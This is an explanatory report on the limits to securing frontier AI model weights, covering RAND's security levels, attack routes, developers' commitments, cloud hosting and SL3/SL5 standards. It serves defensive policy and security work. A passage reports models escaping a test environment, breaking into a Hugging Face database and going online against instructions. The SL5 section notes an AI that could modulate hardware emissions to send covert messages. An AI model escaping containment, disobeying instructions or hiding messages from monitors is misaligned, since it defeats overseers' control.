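# What limits the security of frontier AI model weights: money, leadership, government procedure and political will

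## What is being protected, and what it means for a limit to bind

The weights of an AI model are numbers set during training. A developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network and uses an algorithm to adjust its weights until the network gives useful outputs. The final weights are stored in a file, which is terabytes in size for the largest models. Anyone who copies that file and has the computers to run it can use the model.

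Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Their developers, the cloud companies that host them and several governments all have reasons to protect the weights from theft, and all of them could do more. People disagree about what stops them. The usual explanations are the time it takes to build secure facilities, the expense, company leaders who put speed first, slow government procedure, and politicians who have never insisted on better security. Each calls for a different remedy, so it matters which one is limiting security.

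### Why a copy is worth stealing

Someone who wants a frontier model and cannot steal one has to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, lists what that takes: a reported $78 million in training costs for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, a rumoured ten terabytes or more of training data for GPT-4, and all the refinements the developer made along the way. A thief needs none of this, but still has to pay to run the model, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief also needs to know the architecture (the layout of the network), which a skilled person might infer from the weights. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the study, estimated in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that theft saves at least hundreds of millions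 of dollars, and probably far more counting talent and infrastructure. These prices are old, and he expected them to keep rising.

Money is only one reason to steal model weights. An ordinary customer uses a model through the developer's servers, where the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close the account. A thief who has the weights can run the model without these controls, and no one can recall a copy once it has leaked. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its day, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. RAND's examples are a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

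Competitors might learn a great deal from a developer's training methods as well as its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes these methods as hard to contain because they are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. Weights are much easier to guard because they are stored in a terabyte file that nobody memorises and few people need to read directly, even when they use the model every day.

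### Why constant use makes guarding harder

To serve customers, a developer has to load its model's weights onto many processors, in machines that take requests from the internet around the clock. It therefore can't keep the weights only on an encrypted disk in a vault. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but a processor ordinarily needs them decrypted to compute with them.

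RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service that customers use, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each setting can add another copy of the weights, with its own software and its own set of people with access. Researchers sometimes copy weights to a separate server for convenience.

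One technical answer is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the weights inside a protected enclave even while the model runs. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the strategic next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production. It still needed work two years later, when leaders in industry, government and civil society surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked putting it into practice fourth in importance among the field's needs.

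The size of the file helps the defender. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and hardware caps the only link out of the building at one megabit per second. Copying the file would take about 93 days, long enough for someone to notice. Over a ten-gigabit link it would take about 13 minutes. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such caps. Some thought them an extremely useful safeguard that legitimate users would barely notice, while others thought they would be ineffective and would cripple normal work.

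For the highest level of security, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, with one-way data links and strictly separated parts. Such facilities may be able to protect weights while still serving customers, but they would be a new kind of building and awkward to work in, with limited connectivity and software that operators cannot freely change.

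### Attackers, routes and levels

For the 2024 study, RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, most of them from frontier companies, the security industry or government, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, which it calls attack vectors. Most have a record of success in real attacks on other targets. They fall into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising passwords and other credentials
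- breaking the access-control system itself
- going round that system, for example through a forgotten copy with weaker protection
- attacks peculiar to AI, including distillation, which means training another model on the target's outputs
- eavesdropping and reaching into isolated networks
- physical intrusion, up to a military takeover
- tampering with suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting staff

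Some of these attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38, however, are likely infeasible for criminals and lone insiders but feasible for states.

A thief needs only one route that works, so, as RAND stresses, extra spending against one group of attacks does not make up for a gap in another. Perfect software will not stop a bribed engineer with free access to the weights. Security depends on the weakest defense, so it makes sense to look for a single limit that holds the rest back.

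RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by skill, money, staff, infrastructure and existing access. The top class extends to operations with about 1,000 specialists, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes, and each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | One requirement |
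|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Log which account accesses the weights, and when |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Keep weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Let authorised staff reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | OC4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Cap the output rate in hardware |
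| SL5 | OC5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can. In 2024 RAND also judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, that some of the work might take years, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

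The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed slightly over SL3 and disagreed sharply about the levels above it. A few thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could ever do much to hinder an OC5 operation. RAND intends the levels as a guide, not a standard. They are still the best common measure available, but "SL4" indicates which safeguards are in place more reliably than which attackers will fail.

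### What a binding constraint is

The idea of a binding constraint comes from economics, and its best-known practical use is in the study of poor countries. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, wanted to know why some governments carried out long lists of recommended reforms and got little growth in return. Their answer was that an economy has many faults but only a few of them hold it back at any given time. In their model each fault, or distortion, has a size τ, and a small change in distortion *j* alters welfare *u* as follows:

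du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

The term λⱼ is the direct gain from slightly easing distortion *j*, and it is zero if the constraint is slack. The sum adds up the side effects on every other distorted activity, where μˢ and μᵖ are the values that society and private actors place on that activity. These side effects can be bad enough to turn a sensible reform into a loss. Since hardly anyone can work them out beforehand, the three economists advise governments to start with the distortion that has the largest λ.

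For model weights, the binding constraint is the limit that would raise security most if it were relaxed while the others stayed the same. The warning about side effects also applies. A company that gets more money but doesn't restrict access may rent more data centres and put a copy of the weights in each, making them easier to steal.

A limit can be real and painful without binding. Santos and Hani argue in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that studying schooling alone cannot show whether it is the most binding constraint, because the answer depends on what else a country lacks. By the same reasoning, evidence that secure buildings are slow to arrive does not show that they are the binding limit on weight security unless they are also compared with the other limits.

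Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, put the method into a form that practitioners could use, and MCC's *Constraints Analysis*, from the US government aid agency Millennium Challenge Corporation, turns their tests into plain questions. Adapted to security, they come to four:

1. When this limit eases, does security improve?
2. Do organisations pay a high price, in money, delay or risk, to get round it?
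3. Do organisations that are less exposed to it do better?
4. If another limit eases first, does nothing change?

Brazil and El Salvador both saved and invested little in the 1990s, but the price of borrowing suggested different causes. Brazil's real overnight interest rate was above 30 percent in 1998. El Salvador had some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America, and its banks had so much spare cash that they lent it to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not change. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings was holding Brazil back and that El Salvador lacked investments worth making. Similarly, a developer that spends little on security may be short of money, or it may have plenty but not want more security.

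The third question is about what economists in this tradition call camels and hippos: in a desert the animals that need little water thrive, and the ones that need a lot are missing. A developer that already owns guarded buildings is a camel as far as construction delays go. If it protects its weights no better than a rival that is still waiting for a site, construction delay is probably not what binds. (Probably, because the two companies will differ in other ways as well.)

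The fourth question also comes from El Salvador's experience. The country had ended a civil war, stabilised prices, opened its economy and privatised its utilities, but growth faded after a brief spurt. The Dominican Republic reformed far less, happened to get round its main obstacle, and grew fast for over a decade until a banking crisis in 2002 exposed its weak institutions. When one limit is relaxed, another tends to become the binding one, so a diagnosis can go out of date.

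All four questions are harder to answer for security than for growth. Statisticians measure national income every quarter, but nobody measures how many model weights are stolen. RAND notes that capable intruders usually stay undetected for years, so a year without a detected theft is weak evidence that none occurred. The evidence has to come mostly from which safeguards are in place and how well they hold up when hired testers attack them. Some limits also have no market price. Anyone can look up the rent on a secure building, but not what it would take to change a chief executive's mind.

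### A worked example

An imaginary company has unlimited money, but a building fit for the highest level of protection is 18 months away. Its chief executive, who likes researchers to move fast, refuses to restrict who can access the weights. Restricting access would take six months from the day the chief executive agreed. The company's present premises are good enough for SL3, and everything else is ready.

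A company reaches a security level only when it has met every requirement, so the slowest one determines how long that takes. For SL3, the company needs only the access restrictions. For SL5, it needs both the restrictions and the building, so it cannot reach that level while the refusal stands.

| Goal | Only the chief executive relents | Only the building arrives at once | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
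| SL3 within 12 months | Reached in month 6 | Never reached | Month 6 |
| SL5 within 12 months | Missed; reached in month 18 | Never reached | Month 6 |
| SL5 within 36 months | Reached in month 18 | Never reached | Month 6 |

More money does not change the outcome in any row. For SL3, and for SL5 with three years to spare, the binding constraint is the chief executive, not the missing building. When SL5 is due in a year, easing either limit alone still misses the deadline, so the two bind jointly. A test that relaxes one limit at a time would make it look as if neither binds. If the chief executive is already persuaded, the building binds by itself.

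In the three-year case, the company can put off the decision on access until month 30 and still meet the deadline, but in the meantime any insider can steal the weights. Judging the refusal only by whether the company meets the target date misses this earlier exposure.

What limits the security of weights depends on the level of security required and the deadline. Two people can disagree about money and buildings because one is thinking of stopping criminals by next spring and the other of stopping a hostile intelligence service by 2030.

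### The candidates

Five limits come up repeatedly. *Lead times* are the months or years between a decision and a working safeguard, spent waiting for construction, new hardware or people with rare skills. *Money* covers two complaints, that a company cannot afford protection and that it can but sees too little return. *Leadership* means what executives and boards choose when security slows research or a product launch. *Government procedure* covers what only a state can supply and often supplies slowly, such as security clearances and classified warnings about attackers. *Political will* is the readiness of governments to require protection or to pay for it.

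Gekker and colleagues found some support for nearly all of them. They observe that cost and organisational capacity can delay or prevent the use of an existing technical fix, that hostile states pose threats beyond what any one company can handle, and that some measures need public investment because no company could justify them commercially. Their respondents ranked a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI assets as the most important item. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from some of the recommendations. This is a reason to be careful with the paper's calls for more testing and auditing, but it matters less for the claim about hostile states.

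Some of the five can cause others. Hausmann and colleagues start with the immediate cause of low growth and then look for what lies behind it, and the same method suits the imaginary company. The 18 months may be mostly a wait for a permit, which is government procedure. The chief executive may be refusing for fear of a rival that restricts nothing. A law that bound both companies would remove that fear, but the building would still be 18 months away.

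## How well weights are protected now, by developer and by site

Frontier developers publish more about their planned security than about their current security. They commit to these plans in frontier safety frameworks, where each company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and sets out what it will do when a model acquires them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a framework as of December 2025. All of them except Naver, a South Korean company, address the security of weights.

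### What developers promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of its 2026 rewrite, explains that the original required stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, once a model passed a certain level of ability. Anthropic put a stricter set, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), in place in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed them. At the time, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

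The current policy requires less of the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep ASL-3 protection or better for any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon. For a model that could replace the few specialists able to design new weapons of this kind, it plans protection at least as strong, covering more kinds of misuse. Its industry recommendations for that second kind of model include security roughly equal to RAND's SL4.

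Anthropic also recommends SL4 for models that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. At that stage, the company itself plans to complete some ambitious security research and log all critical development work. It won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because of its rivals. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better on balance than retaining commitments the company would not follow. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

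The table sets Anthropic's July 2026 plan beside what the others had published by December 2025, when METR compared them.

| Developer | Threshold | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better |
| OpenAI | "High" ability, such as helping novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Six groups of practices, including access management and supply-chain security |
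| OpenAI | "Critical" ability, such as helping an expert to create a dangerous new threat | Further safeguards that apply during development, whatever the release plans |
| Google DeepMind | First threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation | SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantial acceleration of AI research | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of AI research | SL4, as a task for the whole field |
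| Meta | High risk | Access for a core research team, with protection against hacking |
| Meta | Critical risk | Access for a small number of experts, with protection as far as feasible and "commercially practicable" |
| Microsoft | High risk | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders; encrypted weights |
| Microsoft | Critical risk | The company's highest level of safeguards |
| Amazon | Critical ability in weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research | "Appropriate safeguards" |
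| xAI | Thresholds tied partly to benchmark scores | Weight-security measures, by METR's count |
| Mainland Chinese developers | No framework on METR's list | No commitment on METR's list |

These promises are hard to compare because the companies define them differently. Google DeepMind names a level on a scale modelled on RAND's. Microsoft names the attackers it wants to stop. OpenAI lists six kinds of security work, which a company could do well or badly and still satisfy the list. Meta's wording at the critical level allows it to take cost into account, which none of the other entries does explicitly.

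How much security a company promises also has little to do with its size. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has four security levels of its own, and the second is meant to make it highly unlikely that state-sponsored thieves could get the weights. Anthropic, whose models are far more capable, does not claim to have achieved that protection.

Lisa Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security*, noted that China may be releasing the weights of most of its models openly. Openly released weights don't need protection from theft, but their developers could still have unreleased models worth stealing. Thiergart also expects sabotage to matter more as the leading countries become more evenly matched.

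### What they have achieved

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 is the fullest public account from a developer. The company judges that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its ASL-3 models. This claim excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable means, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Defending against such insiders, or against states with new attack methods, would take more investment than the company has made so far.

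Anthropic describes ten controls. An employee who wants access to weights needs a second employee's approval. Staff log in with hardware keys that a fake login page can't capture, and their devices run only software the company has approved. Privileged cloud accounts require a fresh login every hour. Network limits slow the copying of terabyte files, and other rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. An intruder with a stolen credential should still be blocked when connecting from an unapproved network location.

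Anthropic's programme is serious, but it falls short of SL3 as RAND defines it, because SL3 covers insiders as well as crime syndicates and Anthropic excludes the insiders best placed to take the weights. A few of its measures go some way towards higher levels. For example, its limits on data leaving the network resemble the output cap that RAND asks for at SL4, except that RAND wants the cap in hardware. Since a thief needs only one open route, excluding those insiders matters more than the partial progress on bandwidth.

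Anthropic drew this line in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained in its changelog that it was mainly concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's refusals) than from theft. It also reasoned that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers but much weaker for foreign intelligence services, which would want the model for their own purposes and have a long record of recruiting people with access.

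In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were at the end of SL2 and on the way to SL3. A few of the most advanced had perhaps begun on some of SL4, and some companies were much lower. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to have the option of SL5. No company had stated its level publicly, so the estimate was her own judgement, and she both works with the companies and campaigns for them to do more. The estimate is over a year old, but Anthropic's account of its own security nine months later falls within her range.

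Audits could in principle replace such estimates. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period, and with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Neither tests whether a company's defences would stop a well-funded thief. Under its current policy, Anthropic also pays an outside firm about once a year to check only whether it has followed its own procedures. The policy requires a full outside review of the risk report when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, can also request an outside review of all or part of the report, which may stay private.

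Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, a news article from July 2026, describes two containment failures that OpenAI had just disclosed. In one, versions of the company's models without their usual guardrails got out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to be isolated and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In the other, an unreleased model hacked its way onto the internet and posted its test results, against instructions. Neither incident involved stolen weights, and a test environment isn't a weight store. But anyone who relies on isolation to protect weights from a determined intruder has to explain why it would work better than it did in the first incident.

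Anthropic is improving its security on a public timetable. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as of May 2026, sets a goal of completing a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. The company also thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and it believes the industry will need SL4 at that point. If both dates hold, its models will have that capability some months before the planned improvements are in place.

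### The record of thefts

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral models that RAND lists as leaked don't contradict this, because in both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders and someone passed one on. Transformer, writing seven months later, described AI companies' security as lacking and warned that an insider might hand a model's weights to a foreign government, but reported no case of this happening.

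Thefts of secrets related to model weights have come to light. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer with ordinary access who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google, a company many people regard as a leader in security.

The absence of publicly known weight thefts is weak evidence of security if most thefts stay secret. As an invented example, suppose five developers each face a 10 percent chance of theft per year for three years. The chance of at least one theft over those fifteen developer-years is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 percent. If only one theft in ten becomes public, each developer-year has a 1 percent chance of producing a public case, and the chance of no public case in all fifteen is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86 percent. If nine thefts in ten became public, that chance would fall to about 24 percent, and the absence of public cases would be much stronger evidence of security.

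Whether a theft of weights becomes known depends on the thief. Someone who posts stolen weights online or tries to sell them reveals the theft. An intelligence service has good reason to keep quiet, and the developer may never notice. We can therefore learn something from the record about amateurs and ordinary criminals, but very little about states. Companies can also be slow to disclose incidents they know about. OpenAI seems to have disclosed the second of its July incidents at least ten weeks after it happened.

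### Owned and rented data centres

A site here means any data centre or system that holds a usable copy of the weights, whoever owns it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run large clouds and can keep their own models in their own buildings. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral give up physical control of the hardware when they serve models from other companies' data centres, as Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CLOAKLM*. The three Georgia Institute of Technology computer scientists study how an outsider could read weights off the processors that run a model.

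Published commitments don't show that developers that own their data centers protect weights better than those that rent. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for a model that gives real help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic, which serves its models partly from Google's cloud, describes protection of about that standard or slightly better. This suggests that the lack of a secure building isn't the main thing holding developers back, but the evidence is weak because Google may well do more than it promises.

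Training and serving expose weights in different ways. During training the weights change constantly, and developers keep them on a few purpose-built clusters under close control. Once the model is finished, its weights are fixed, and the developer copies them to many machines, in different places and often of different types, where they stay in the processors' memory while the model answers millions of requests. Jain and colleagues conclude that serving is the riskier stage, because someone who can see only a fragment of the model at a time can come back for the rest.

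In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main models through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and its own direct service. A version for national security work ran on two other Amazon networks, for users with government clearances. Each of these services and networks may involve several data centres.

Unreleased models add to the total. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Transformer notes that researchers also work with versions that lack the public product's refusals. Such a version could be worth more than the public one to a thief who wants help with weapons or hacking, and fewer people outside the company would know it existed.

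### Who controls what when a cloud company hosts the model

A developer in its own building can set every rule itself. In a rented one, control is split roughly like this:

| | Developer's own data centre | Cloud provider's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Building and guards | Developer | Provider |
| People who can touch the machines | Developer's staff and contractors | Provider's staff and contractors |
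| Servers, cables and links between processors | Developer | Provider |
| Software that runs the model | Developer | Developer |
| Encryption keys | Developer | Depends on the contract and the design |

A developer has the most control over its encryption keys. It might store them in the provider's key service, under rules it sets, or keep them in hardware that only its own staff control. The second option gives the provider's staff less to steal, but the weights are still unencrypted in the processor's memory whenever the model is running.

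Jain and colleagues describe three positions from which an attacker might read that memory, or the traffic to and from it, without breaking the developer's software:

- another customer's machine on the same network
- another customer's processor on the same high-speed links
- a device that someone inside the building attaches to the hardware

Earlier researchers rebuilt a neural network without loss by recording the traffic between a server's main processor and its graphics processor. A frontier model spread over many processors would take more work to copy this way, but the developer's software would be no more likely to detect the copying.

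Confidential computing, the technique RAND's experts favoured, closes part of this gap. It encrypts the traffic between processors and keeps the provider's own software out. Jain and colleagues estimate that it adds roughly 10 to 20 percent in delay, and conclude that most models still run without it. The protection fails if even one machine is outside the protected group. Current hardware also restricts who may read the processor's memory but doesn't encrypt the contents, so a physical probe might still recover them. Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the memory so that a raw copy is unintelligible, and claim only that this makes theft harder. They are promoting their own remedy, but the basic division, in which the developer is in charge of the software and the provider of the hardware, doesn't depend on it.

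In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that a developer's weights can be no safer than its cloud providers make them. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, but it kept weights in the data centres of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all compete with it. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, the thieves would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.

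Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud. A second reply from Anthropic's side was that the scenario fell outside the policy, because the May 2025 change had excluded sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that this expanded "insider" from the 50 to 100 people most readers would imagine to perhaps 2,000 or 3,000, many of them employed by rivals. The response from Anthropic's side was that far fewer than thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights, and that someone who can log in to a machine can't necessarily steal the data on it.

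Both sides thought such a theft unlikely. Habryka put the chance that one of the three companies would judge an attempt worth the risk within a year at around 6 percent, and others in the discussion thought that far too high, given the prison sentences and lost business that would follow. A state that recruits a technician at a cloud company is a more plausible thief than the company's own management. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, which leaves it unclear whether that technician counts as one. If cloud staff do count, Anthropic's main security claim excludes some of the people closest to the hardware, and if they don't, Anthropic is claiming to resist people whom another company hires and supervises.

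Because of this split, a chief executive who wants better protection can't simply order it. The developer can change its own software and access rules, but to change anything below those, it has to negotiate with a supplier or move the model somewhere else. The cloud provider can secure a building and still lose the weights because a developer is careless.

### Adding up the sites

More sites mean more chances for a thief, and the size of the effect is easy to underestimate. If site *i* has a chance pᵢ of losing its copy in a given year, and the risks are independent of one another, the chance that at least one copy gets out is:

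P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Nobody knows the real values, so the figures below are invented.

| Ten sites | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| All ten at 2% | 18.3% |
| Nine at 2%, one at 10% | 25.0% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 10% | 17.8% |
| Nine at 2%, one with no risk at all | 16.6% |
| All ten at 0.2% | 2.0% |

If a developer keeps a model's weights at ten sites, each with a 2 percent chance of theft a year, the chance that they are stolen from at least one site is almost one in five every year. If the risk at one site rises to 10 percent, the total rises to a quarter. The developer can bring the total back down by repairing that site or by halving the risk at all nine of the others, which would presumably cost far more. When all ten sites are at 2 percent, making one of them perfectly secure hardly lowers the total. To reduce the total to 2 percent, the developer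 has to make every site about ten times safer or remove the weights from nine of them. This is also a reason to confine unencrypted weights to an enclave in one facility.

The calculation is wrong if the risks are connected, and some of them surely are. Ten sites may share software, administrators and an equipment supplier. In the extreme case, the 2 percent is the chance that someone finds a single flaw that gives access to all ten. The overall risk is then 2 percent, not 18, and closing nine sites would not reduce it. The overall risk from ten sites at 2 percent each can be anywhere from 2 to 20 percent, depending on how the risks are connected.

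Real sites probably have both kinds of risk. If the original ten sites also shared a flaw with a 5 percent chance of exposing everything, the total risk would be about 22 percent. Closing nine sites would cut that to about 7 percent, while removing the shared flaw would cut it only to 18 percent. With one site left, though, the shared flaw would account for most of the remaining risk, and fixing it would then be the better use of money.

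Attackers also choose their targets, which a fixed set of percentages can't reflect. A thief who wants one copy will look for the easiest place to get it, so hardening nine sites may lead to more attempts on the tenth. Outsiders learn little from a developer's report of excellent security at its main data centre unless they know where else the weights are.

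## What can be built in months and what takes years

A developer that decides to protect its weights better can change some things within weeks, such as who may log in to a server. But it can't quickly shield a finished building, and it can't alter a chip after it has been made. Two frameworks from 2026 show roughly which work can be done soon and which takes years. RAND designed the SL3 framework so that a developer could put it in place within a year, while the SL5 framework covers only the work that has to start years ahead.

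### SL3 within a year

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 security controls for developers to add step by step over six to 12 months. RAND adapted the controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard catalogue. They cover 31 attack vectors that organised criminals or insiders could feasibly use.

Developers can meet some of SL3's requirements quickly because these consist of software and rules on machines they already run. For example, RAND's 2024 requirement that staff reach the weights only through a restrictive interface needs programmers but no construction. A developer that serves its model from several clouds will probably take longer, because it has to make the change at every site and may need its providers to cooperate.

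RAND's six to 12 months for reaching SL3 is a design goal and isn't based on how long any developer took. But even twice that would be short compared with how long developers have known about the gap. If Anthropic had started on RAND's SL3 measures in May 2025, when it excluded the best-placed insiders from its security claim, it would have finished by May 2026 at the slower end of RAND's estimate, or by May 2027 at half that speed. Anthropic attributed the gap to investment. Lead times are therefore unlikely to explain why a well-funded developer remains below SL3.

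### SL5 as an option

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and now has a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and people from data-centre companies. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), has 43 controls in ten families, also based on NIST's catalogue. SL3 has 262 controls. The SL5 draft has fewer because it includes only those that need planning years in advance, and the finished standard will add most of the controls in existing high-security government baselines.

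The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, the American non-profit that houses the group, gives three to six months.) A developer would spend the years beforehand getting the buildings, hardware and people, which it could do without yet committing to the slower working methods that SL5 imposes.

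At SL5, development, training and internal use take place on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains weight enclaves, which hold every system that directly touches the protected weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed software runs in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Researchers, or AI models doing research, can still run unreviewed code on confined machines elsewhere on the network.

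The main customer Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is a developer close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from its best models by using them for research than by selling access to them, so it could accept cutting them off from the internet.

### The building

Each part of the network has to be in what the draft calls a Red Zone, built to a suitable subset of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where staff handle its most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken enclosure, normally without windows, and pipes, cables and air ducts have to pass through without leaving a gap. People enter through two sets of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Areas called Black Zones can share the building but have no network path to anything protected.

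The enclosure also has to keep signals in. Computers give off radio waves and draw power in patterns that depend on what they are computing, and a well-equipped eavesdropper can learn secrets from both. The draft requires radio shielding around the zone, conditioned power lines and no wireless devices. Racks that process protected weights in an enclave also need their own shielded enclosures, which reduce signal power by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels) over a wide range of frequencies. These measures are meant to guard against both spies outside the walls and an advanced AI model that might vary its hardware's emissions to send covert messages.

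A developer has to order most of this before construction starts, because the shielding, ducts and power supply are part of the structure. If it rents, the landlord has to agree to build this way. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that the data centres now being built are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers.

It's also not yet clear exactly what to order. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much shielding the racks need, whether an enclave should be a separate rack, room or building, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several zones share. A developer that gets the shielding wrong can buy new racks, but one that chooses the wrong kind of enclave could have to rebuild. The developer's own security chief would certify the result, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much that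 is worth compared with government accreditation.

### The accelerators

Accelerators are the specialised processors that train and run AI models. For use in an enclave, they need several features that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server:

- an identity fixed during manufacture, and a key store that the server can't read
- memory that the accelerator itself can close to the server
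- encrypted connections to other accelerators
- a check that blocks any code without a valid signature
- protection against physical tampering

Only chip companies can build security features into their chips, and they have to do so before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A developer therefore has to talk to its suppliers while the design is still open and write the features into its purchase contracts. When the chips arrive, the developer tests a sample to see whether the protections work. A developer that waits until a chip is on sale can only choose among the features the chip already has.

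In March 2026, commercial accelerators still fell short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area in the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checking, and commercial suppliers' security claims excluded physical attacks. Gekker and colleagues also judge that current confidential computing was not designed for sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. The secure weight module they describe is still a proposal. This tamper-resistant device would store the weights and do all the computing inside, with no general-purpose software and only a minimal interface to the outside.

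Even an accelerator with every feature on the list might leak data, because an attacker could run small, permitted operations in a sequence that carries data out. Firmware could prevent this by allowing only approved sequences, as researchers demonstrated in a 2024 design called Ascend-CC. Developers could also merge operations into larger units and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This second method wouldn't require waiting for a chip maker, but it might be harder to run. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether such methods can handle everything a developer does with weights, or whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

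### Links between facilities

An SL5 network can cover several sites, including offices far from the data centre. The developer installs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, at each connection between sites. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5 percent chance of knowing a secret flaw in each device. If the flaws are unrelated, the attacker has a 0.25 percent chance of getting through both, but the second device adds little protection if both contain the same faulty component.

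Companies can buy encryptors that meet the required federal standard, FIPS 140-3 at Level 3. The US government and its contractors can also get higher-grade encryptors certified by the National Security Agency, which might be preferable. Any enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when it is encrypted. This is stricter than the rule for rooms that hold classified intelligence, where only unencrypted traffic needs this protection.

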